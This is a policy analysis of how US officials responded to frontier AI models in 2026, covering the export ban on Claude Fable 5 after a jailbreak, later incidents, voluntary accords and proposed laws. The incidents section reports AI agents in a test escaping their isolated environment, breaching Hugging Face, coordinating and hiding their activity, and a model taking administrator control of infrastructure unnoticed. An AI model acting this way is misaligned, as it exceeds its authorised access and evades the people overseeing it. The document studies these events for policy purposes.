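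The announcement may also have made it harder for Trump to abandon the order after 21 May. By then voters, bankers and members of Congress had had six weeks to hear about Mythos, and doing nothing would have been easier if only a few officials had known about it. But Bessent and his allies still wanted the order, Bannon's group wanted a stronger one, and the shorter review gave Trump a version he was willing to sign.

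## The export ban on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public seven days after Trump signed his voluntary order, and the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. Officials were reacting to a report from Amazon, not to an announcement by Anthropic. But Anthropic had spent two months telling them how dangerous the underlying model was, so even a small failure in its safeguards could look like an emergency.

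### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release of Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company changed its position in less than three months. On 9 June it launched two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to selected organisations. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

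Anthropic wrote in its launch post that without its safeguards people could misuse Fable "to cause serious damage". It had offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most of what the safeguards block. Anthropic also disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and said that preventing them all was probably impossible. It hoped to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they succeeded.

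The next day Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for binding law. He wanted independent testers to examine the largest models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse him of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

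On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable to give information about cyberattacks it was supposed to withhold. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a ban, which may have made its warning more credible. But Amazon may not have volunteered the warning. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable.

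Events moved quickly on Friday 12 June (times are Eastern):

- In the morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, by one official's account.
- At 1 p.m. a government caller gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", according to a source at Anthropic.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence.
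- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic's source told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. That could be true even if there had been hours of earlier talks, if officials had discussed the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat. The two sides also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, while a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew the date and did not object.

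On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, because they could vet a list of organisations but not the public.

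The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The commitments are vague, and the launch post had already described monitoring for jailbreaks, so officials probably gained only the extra safeguards and a more cooperative company.

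### An unpublished letter

The government did not publish the letter of 12 June. Public knowledge of it comes from Anthropic and from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw and an official who confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. According to that report, the letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. It threatened civil and criminal penalties and applied "until further notice".

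The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over products with both civilian and military uses. Exporters normally check whether their product is on a public control list. Under the Act, Commerce can also require a licence for a particular export by writing privately to one company, even if the product is not on the list. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Public rules often follow these letters, which usually concern specific customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

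Just Security expected the letter to rely on a power to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but the copy Bloomberg saw cited rules on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The letter's restrictions are much broader than either purpose. A British MP said the ban cut off British hospitals that had been using Fable. Officials could argue that a customer in an allied country might share an account with a Chinese spy, but a customer in the United States might do the same.

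Export law is also a poor fit for a model like Fable. An exported chip physically leaves the country and goes to a buyer named in the paperwork. When someone in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only a question and an answer cross the border. Reddie argues that this leaves companies and regulators unsure what an export is. In 2009 Commerce advised that renting out computing power over the internet was a service its export rules did not cover. Selling a model's answers is not quite the same, but the advice shows how far the June letter went beyond older practice. By contrast, the encryption controls of the 1990s and the Dutch licence of 2012 covered things that someone would send abroad, a program and a manuscript respectively.

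The letter partly avoided this problem by including "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company exports controlled technology if it gives a foreigner in the United States access to it. The rule works for a laboratory that knows its staff, but Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to verify them in real time. The order therefore cut off all Americans, even though in theory it exempted them.

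Anthropic might have kept serving a few customers whose staff it could check, but the order took effect immediately and a mistake could have led to prosecution. Shutting everything down was the safe choice for the company, and it also made the order look as drastic as possible.

Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the export ban a "wake-up call" about depending on another country's technology, and several other foreign politicians called for their countries to control their own AI. The ban was meant to protect American security, but it may therefore have given allies a reason to buy fewer American models.

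### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks gave the government's side on X. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

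Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she may not have seen everything officials had. But she and Alex Stamos both gave technical reasons for their doubts, and the officials quoted in these accounts gave none.

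The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and Moussouris thought Fable was doing what its makers intended. Yet the launch post had said Opus 4.8 would handle requests that the classifiers identified as related to cybersecurity. If Fable itself answered such requests, the safeguards had missed something, even if the answers were harmless. Anthropic was probably right that this failure did little damage, but officials had reason to wonder what else the classifiers might miss.

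A serious jailbreak would explain why the government acted that week. It would not explain the choice of an export control as well, since an American criminal could use the same technique. Sacks also wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", which suggests officials were at least as concerned about the company's reaction as about the flaw.

### Trust, old quarrels and China

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to Amazon's report (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) took its title from another official, who said some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now regretted it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first answer to the report was that "this is not a real issue".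 Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei in one call that he was making a bad decision.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous people defending a controversial decision, who could easily call the company dismissive afterwards. But both sides agree that Amodei spent the calls arguing that the jailbreak was minor, and Anthropic denies only that it refused to resolve the matter. A breakdown of trust also explains the speed of the ban better than the jailbreak does, because officials who trusted the company could have given it the weekend to prepare a fix.

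Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. Compliance with that order was voluntary, so if officials punished a company for not following it, the scheme was turning into a form of licensing. Sacks had warned Trump about that kind of licensing in May, but by June he was defending the result.

Critics suspected that the ban was retaliation in an older dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company was challenging that designation in court. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, could not tell whether the ban was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

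Hostility towards Anthropic does not explain the timing well on its own. Officials had known about the launch in advance, and those who only wanted to hurt the company could have objected before 9 June or kept the controls in place after 30 June. Even a short ban could do harm, though, because Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public. The hostility more likely mattered indirectly, because a company with few allies in the administration gets less benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong.

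Reports that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos are poorly sourced. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person, who said officials suspected such access. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

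Axios reported a similar and somewhat better supported story. According to the White House, officials had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said this involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without being threatened. If both reports concern the same case, the group got Mythos through the restricted release and did not need a jailbreak.

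This would help explain why the government chose export law and why the letter cited rules about foreign military intelligence. Officials who had threatened export controls in late May would naturally turn to them in June. But export rules may just have been the quickest ones available, as they were for the Dutch government in 2012.

### Whether Anthropic's own warnings caused the ban

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Girnus meant that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually persuade a government to treat it as one.

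This is probably wrong as a statement about the law. An is-informed letter depends on the Commerce Department's own view of the risk, and the June letter apparently did not quote Anthropic. The department could have sent such a letter to a company that had never issued a warning.

It is more plausible as a claim about politics. The April announcement was old by June, but Anthropic had just repeated the warning twice, in the launch post of 9 June and in Amodei's essay the next day, where he called Mythos Preview perhaps the most "emblematic" evidence of AI's power and risks. Sacks then used the company's reputation against it, writing that Anthropic had always put safety first but this time had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He wrote this the day after the ban, so it shows how the government justified its decision, but the actual reasons may have been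 different.

The treatment of GPT-5.5 looks like a way to test the claim. Anthropic said that OpenAI's model could find the same flaws, yet officials restricted only Claude Fable 5, whose dangers Anthropic had made widely known.

But the two cases differed in several ways that could also have led to a ban:

- Amazon had complained to the government about Fable, and no similar complaint about GPT-5.5 is known.
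- OpenAI was not in court with the Pentagon, and officials had not accused it of giving a model to a China-linked company.
- GPT-5.5 had already been on sale without any known catastrophe, while Fable was three days old.
- Fable was probably the more capable hacker. Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world, and the British tests in May had put a late version of its predecessor somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5.

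The difference in ability between the models weakens Anthropic's argument most. An official could accept that GPT-5.5 would find every flaw in Amazon's report and still worry about what Fable could do with an improved jailbreak. An administration official gave Axios much the same reason, saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set".

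That remark also shows why the effects of the warning and the ability are hard to separate. Officials must have based their view of Mythos's abilities partly on what Anthropic had been telling them in briefings since March. If they restricted Fable because they believed those briefings, the warnings contributed to the ban by informing them. Government testers might have told officials the same thing if Anthropic had kept quiet, though perhaps not by June.

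The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as the German broadcaster DW also reported. This suggests that a less alarming reputation did not exempt a developer once its model was capable enough. But OpenAI got a request instead of an order with penalties, perhaps because it had better relations with the administration, or because GPT-5.6 was not yet on general release and officials had time to ask.

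The evidence suggests that Amazon's report triggered the ban and that distrust of Anthropic made it abrupt. The warnings probably mattered mainly because they convinced officials that an escaped Mythos would be a disaster. They may have made a restriction more likely without being enough to cause one, since the government had known about Mythos for more than two months and had let Anthropic launch Fable.

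Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the ban would discourage developers from being open with the government about future models. Developers could draw that lesson even if they were unsure whether Anthropic's candour had caused the ban, because the most outspoken company had received the harshest treatment.

### Arguing that a small failure is small

Anthropic's warnings also made the ban harder to argue against. The company had said that the model was dangerous but that the safeguards made it safe to sell. When someone got past part of the safeguards, Anthropic had to persuade officials that this did not matter much.

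The hypothetical official described earlier restricted a model once the chance of a hazard passed 20%, because a restriction did 20 units of harm and a hazardous model did 100. If the developer convinces her that the hazard would do 400 units of harm, she will restrict the model once the chance that its safeguards fail passes 5%. She therefore needs less doubt about the safeguards to justify a ban when the developer describes the underlying model in more alarming terms.

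The burden of the restriction also matters, and Anthropic had a good argument on this point. It said the government was recalling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If that raised the burden from 20 to 80, the tolerable chance of failure would go back up to 20%, even with the harm at 400. Withholding Mythos Preview in April had placed little burden on the public because nobody had come to rely on it, but by 12 June businesses had started to build on Fable.

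In its statement that evening, Anthropic mainly compared Fable with other models. It argued that the safeguards brought Fable's risks down to roughly those of models already on sale, and that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so banning models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to a rule for all models, but officials were applying theirs only to models at Mythos's level. There is at least a case for a stricter standard for a model that can break into most software.

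Taken too far, the comparison would also undermine the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because a model no more dangerous than its rivals would not need a restricted release. Anthropic could answer that the jailbreak had unlocked only abilities that rival models already had, while the dangerous ones stayed blocked. That answer is consistent and may well have been true. But it required officials to accept within hours the company's judgement about what a new jailbreak could not do, when they already thought the company was not taking them seriously.

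The launch post had admitted that jailbreaks were likely, so Anthropic was not inventing an excuse. It might have done better to agree with the government beforehand on how to respond when someone found one, including how quickly to report it and which findings would require a pause. A pause of a few days would have lost some revenue, but accepting that loss would have signalled that the company believed its own warnings. One source told Axios that the ban "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

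### What Anthropic had asked for

In the same statement, Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Amodei had already published this position two days earlier, and his proposal differed considerably from the order.

| Amodei's proposal | What happened on 12 June |
|---|---|
| A qualified third party tests each of the largest models | The government acted on a report from Amazon, an investor and supplier |
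| The government may act only on four named risks | Officials spoke of hacking, but the letter gave no reason |
| The law protects developers from favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Commerce wrote privately to one company |
| The government may block or reverse a release | The letter had this effect |

The last row shows why critics thought Anthropic had got what it wanted. But a company can support regulation and still object when a government restricts its product without giving specific grounds.

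One weakness of the proposal is that Amodei did not say in his essay what the government should do about a dangerous model before Congress passed the statute. He wrote that the risks were "clearly here", and also that Congress could take several years to act. An official who agreed with him on both points would use whatever powers she already had rather than wait.

Amodei wanted AI to be regulated the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and that model also allows faster action than Anthropic's statement might suggest. In March 2019 the agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after a second fatal crash, long before investigators had finished. But it published the order and its reasons, and it had two crashes as evidence. By that standard, the government may have been entitled to act quickly against Fable, but not without explaining its evidence to Anthropic.

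Amodei also wrote in the essay that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", while current models were more like cars, aircraft or drugs. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, later quoted the nuclear comparison to argue that he was using fear to crush his competitors. The events of June do not fit that argument well, because the first serious American restriction on a model applied to Anthropic and left its main competitor free to sell. Anthropic could still have been trying to shape regulation for its own benefit, in the hope that a later law would suit it better.

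### How far the government went

On the scale from 0 to 5, the June measures rank as follows.

| Response | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to Anthropic on 12 June | 1 | Officials demanded a withdrawal, but the models stayed online |
| Commerce letter of 12 June | 4 in form, 5 in effect | It required a licence for foreigners, and everyone lost access |
| Letter of 26 June | 4 | Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 only to approved organisations |
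| Terms of 30 June | 2, with an element of 3 | Anthropic made commitments, including to report malicious activity |
| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | 1 in form, close to 4 in effect | OpenAI was to limit the model to vetted partners |

The letter of 12 June was the administration's first order to an AI company to restrict a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The newsletter predicted that such interventions would become more frequent, and said that a government willing to block hacking tools might also forbid other hazardous work, such as fully automating AI research.

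The terms of 30 June were mild, but by then officials had claimed a broader power. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

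## Incidents, paused models and calls for binding law, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Until then developers had mostly warned about what their models might do, so the attack offers a way to compare how governments respond to warnings and to actual incidents. By 4 December the attack had influenced what American officials asked of developers, but neither Congress nor the president had imposed a binding rule on any model because of it.

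### An attack that began as a test

During a hacking test that OpenAI was running, two of its models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. About 700 agents took part, and they communicated with one another and tried to hide what they were doing (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*). METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

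Other disclosures followed. Anthropic admitted the same month that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during tests. An experimental version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, took administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately. In September OpenAI said that its models had visited the websites of two federal agencies but had read only public information.

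The July attack came closer to being a focusing event than any launch announcement did, because it had an identifiable victim, Hugging Face, although most voters had never used it.

### What officials did about it

Some of the measures that followed the attack were already under way before OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting for developers of the largest models, on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, so they almost certainly began drafting it earlier. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before the disclosure. The Senate inquiry that Josh Hawley opened in September is more clearly linked to the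 attack, because he asked OpenAI about the breach itself.

Meanwhile, the government kept buying from OpenAI, and officials evidently did not see the breach as a reason to avoid the company. Kelley (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models became available for federal work in early August, weeks after one of them had taken part in the attack.

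House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Campaigners used the incidents to press for faster action. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations argued that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts "demand a strong response". They called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Several signatories had campaigned for AI regulation for years, so the incidents probably strengthened their case more than they changed it.

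President Trump was unmoved. He said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported, and he called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington while the industry itself issued urgent warnings.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in a document called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions, which Al Bayan's *ألتمان* sets out:

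- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in well-defended real systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to cross this threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had escaped from a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development in August, when early results suggested that it might be Critical. The company released Astra two days after the announcement. Fadilpašić (2026) contrasted the warning with the launch in the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

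The release had limits. Selected companies got Astra first, with developers and paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, and OpenAI kept its strongest hacking abilities for approved security researchers. By the company's figures, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. If the attempts were independent, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of getting through at least once:

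1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, because a user can learn from a failed attempt and OpenAI can close the account of someone who keeps trying. Still, OpenAI launched Astra knowing that its safeguards would sometimes fail, whereas in June officials had treated a partial failure of Fable 5's safeguards as a threat to national security.

No government has publicly restricted Astra. OpenAI submitted it for the voluntary review that Trump's June order had set up, and Altman told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to the safeguards. His statement is the only public evidence of this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its review framework by early August but did not publish it, and that neither side has to disclose the results or even confirm that a review took place. Officials may have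 made private requests, but Astra still went on the market. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a further version for finding software flaws (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

### Why Astra fared better than Fable

OpenAI's label was at least as alarming as anything Anthropic had said about Fable, and more exact. If alarming labels were enough to bring restrictions, Astra should have had a harder time. Several other differences could explain why it did not:

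- Astra went through the review. When Anthropic launched Fable, the June order was a week old and officials had not yet written the framework.
- OpenAI had a record of cooperating. In early June it promised to comply with the order (Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), and three weeks later it limited GPT-5.6 at the administration's request (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, and officials thought it had dismissed Amazon's report.
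- Amazon had complained about Fable to the Treasury secretary. No similar complaint about Astra has become public.
- Officials had a few days to object before most customers could use Astra, while Anthropic had released Fable to everyone at once.
- Fable had been back on sale for two months, so a public model with strong hacking abilities was no longer new.
- The June ban had cut off American businesses and annoyed allies, which gave officials a reason not to repeat it.

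The first two probably mattered most, because they match officials' complaints about Anthropic in June. Altman stressed that the review was optional. "But we of course did it," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

The comparison also suggests that an incident alone is not enough to bring a restriction. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company less than two months before Astra's launch. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved, but officials could still have delayed the launch as punishment, and they did not.

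One could object that the review was itself a restriction, because the voluntary scheme had already started to work like licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a licensing bill as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. On that view, Astra had a licence and Fable did not, and the cases differ less in how much control the government claimed than in how well each company handled it.

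### A model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI treated the next version more strictly than any government had treated Astra. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and telling the user what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, because a model that is too cautious about its limits may give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 was less inclined to give up than earlier models.

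OpenAI gave something up with this decision, but customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only an upgrade. The decision became public the day before Trump was to meet the heads of several AI companies, which would have been a good moment to show restraint. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

Outside researchers welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups of AI agents behave, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone debated whether to withhold it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of the industry,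 saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see."

### From an essay to a voluntary accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down and open its models to outside evaluation. Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which by then included xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

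The administration then set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which in October told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

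The summer's incidents most clearly influenced the companies' agreement to controls that would "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. Anthropic's spring warnings about Mythos had mainly concerned people who might use a model to attack others, and the June order dealt with that risk. By December officials were also asking companies to prevent models from carrying out attacks on their own, though they were not compelling the companies any more than before.

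Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promised. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but cannot suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi was glad that OpenAI had signed the agreements voluntarily but pointed out that they do not give the evaluators an employee's access.

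### The statements of 30 November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. "Many" is imprecise, and worried staff have more reason to talk to a reporter. Six days later Amodei confirmed part of the report when he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its releases and the training of its next model, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

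He did so in a second essay, which proposed five rules for Congress to put into law. InfoCom gives the fullest account of them:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
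4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block releases. A rule limited to releases would not have covered the July attack, so the extension to training and internal use fits events since then.

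Anthropic itself plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days. Amodei justifies the difference by arguing that a company that waits alone falls behind, and that only a law can make everyone comply. He called his six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, and they rose by more than 10% on the day of the essay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

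Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay within hours. They wanted limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen presented all this as the industry "begging" to be stopped. That description fits Amodei's essay better than Hassabis's statement, in which he supported a principle and spoke of getting the "balance right". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside his company.

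The same day, Anthropic warned more specifically that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. Officials can respond to a warning within days when they only have to give advice. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but by the end of the week the NSA had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography, while the White House said that such discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

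### Who would bear the cost

David Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the approach would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. This is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't make compliance cheaper for the companies that build them. A better answer to Sacks is to exempt those companies, as SB 53 does. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a small company can afford. But supporters of regulation cannot easily give both answers, because exempting small models leaves a gap if those models are dangerous, while covering them imposes the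 burden Sacks describes.

Sacks's objection is strongest for a company that customises someone else's large model. A law could treat the customised version as a new frontier model, or leave responsibility with the original developer. Leaving it with the developer would spare most of the businesses Sacks was describing, but would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls it.

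### Federal bills and federal action by 4 December

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement", but Congress had stronger bills to consider. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
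| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast a model's abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues, who favour regulation, think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills but regret that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to go further and require AI companies to obtain a public charter, as national banks do, but her plan is a framework and not yet a bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

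The incidents are only one possible reason for these bills. The Business Times attributes the better prospects for legislation to the Democrats' victories in November and to public worry about security and the economy. Lau and colleagues report that a cross-party group of House members formed an AI caucus that month and plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. The incidents partly prompted that plan, but the members might have formed a caucus anyway because AI mattered to so many voters in the election.

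Trump can also veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if all of them voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The Commerce Department did take binding action on AI in November, but it concerned chips. In late October The New York Times reported on suspected Chinese espionage involving Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 16 November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The department may have been preparing the rule before the scandal. Still, a spying case fell under an existing law and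 matched an existing fear of China, while no agency had an equally convenient power against a model that attacked a company during a test.

### What drove the state laws

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues that states have acted because Congress has not (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The timing fits his explanation better than one based on the summer's incidents. Connecticut legislators held a committee hearing on SB 5, a broad AI bill, on 4 March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By 7 May a technology trade group was asking the governor to veto it (Broadband Breakfast (2026), in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*), but he signed it.

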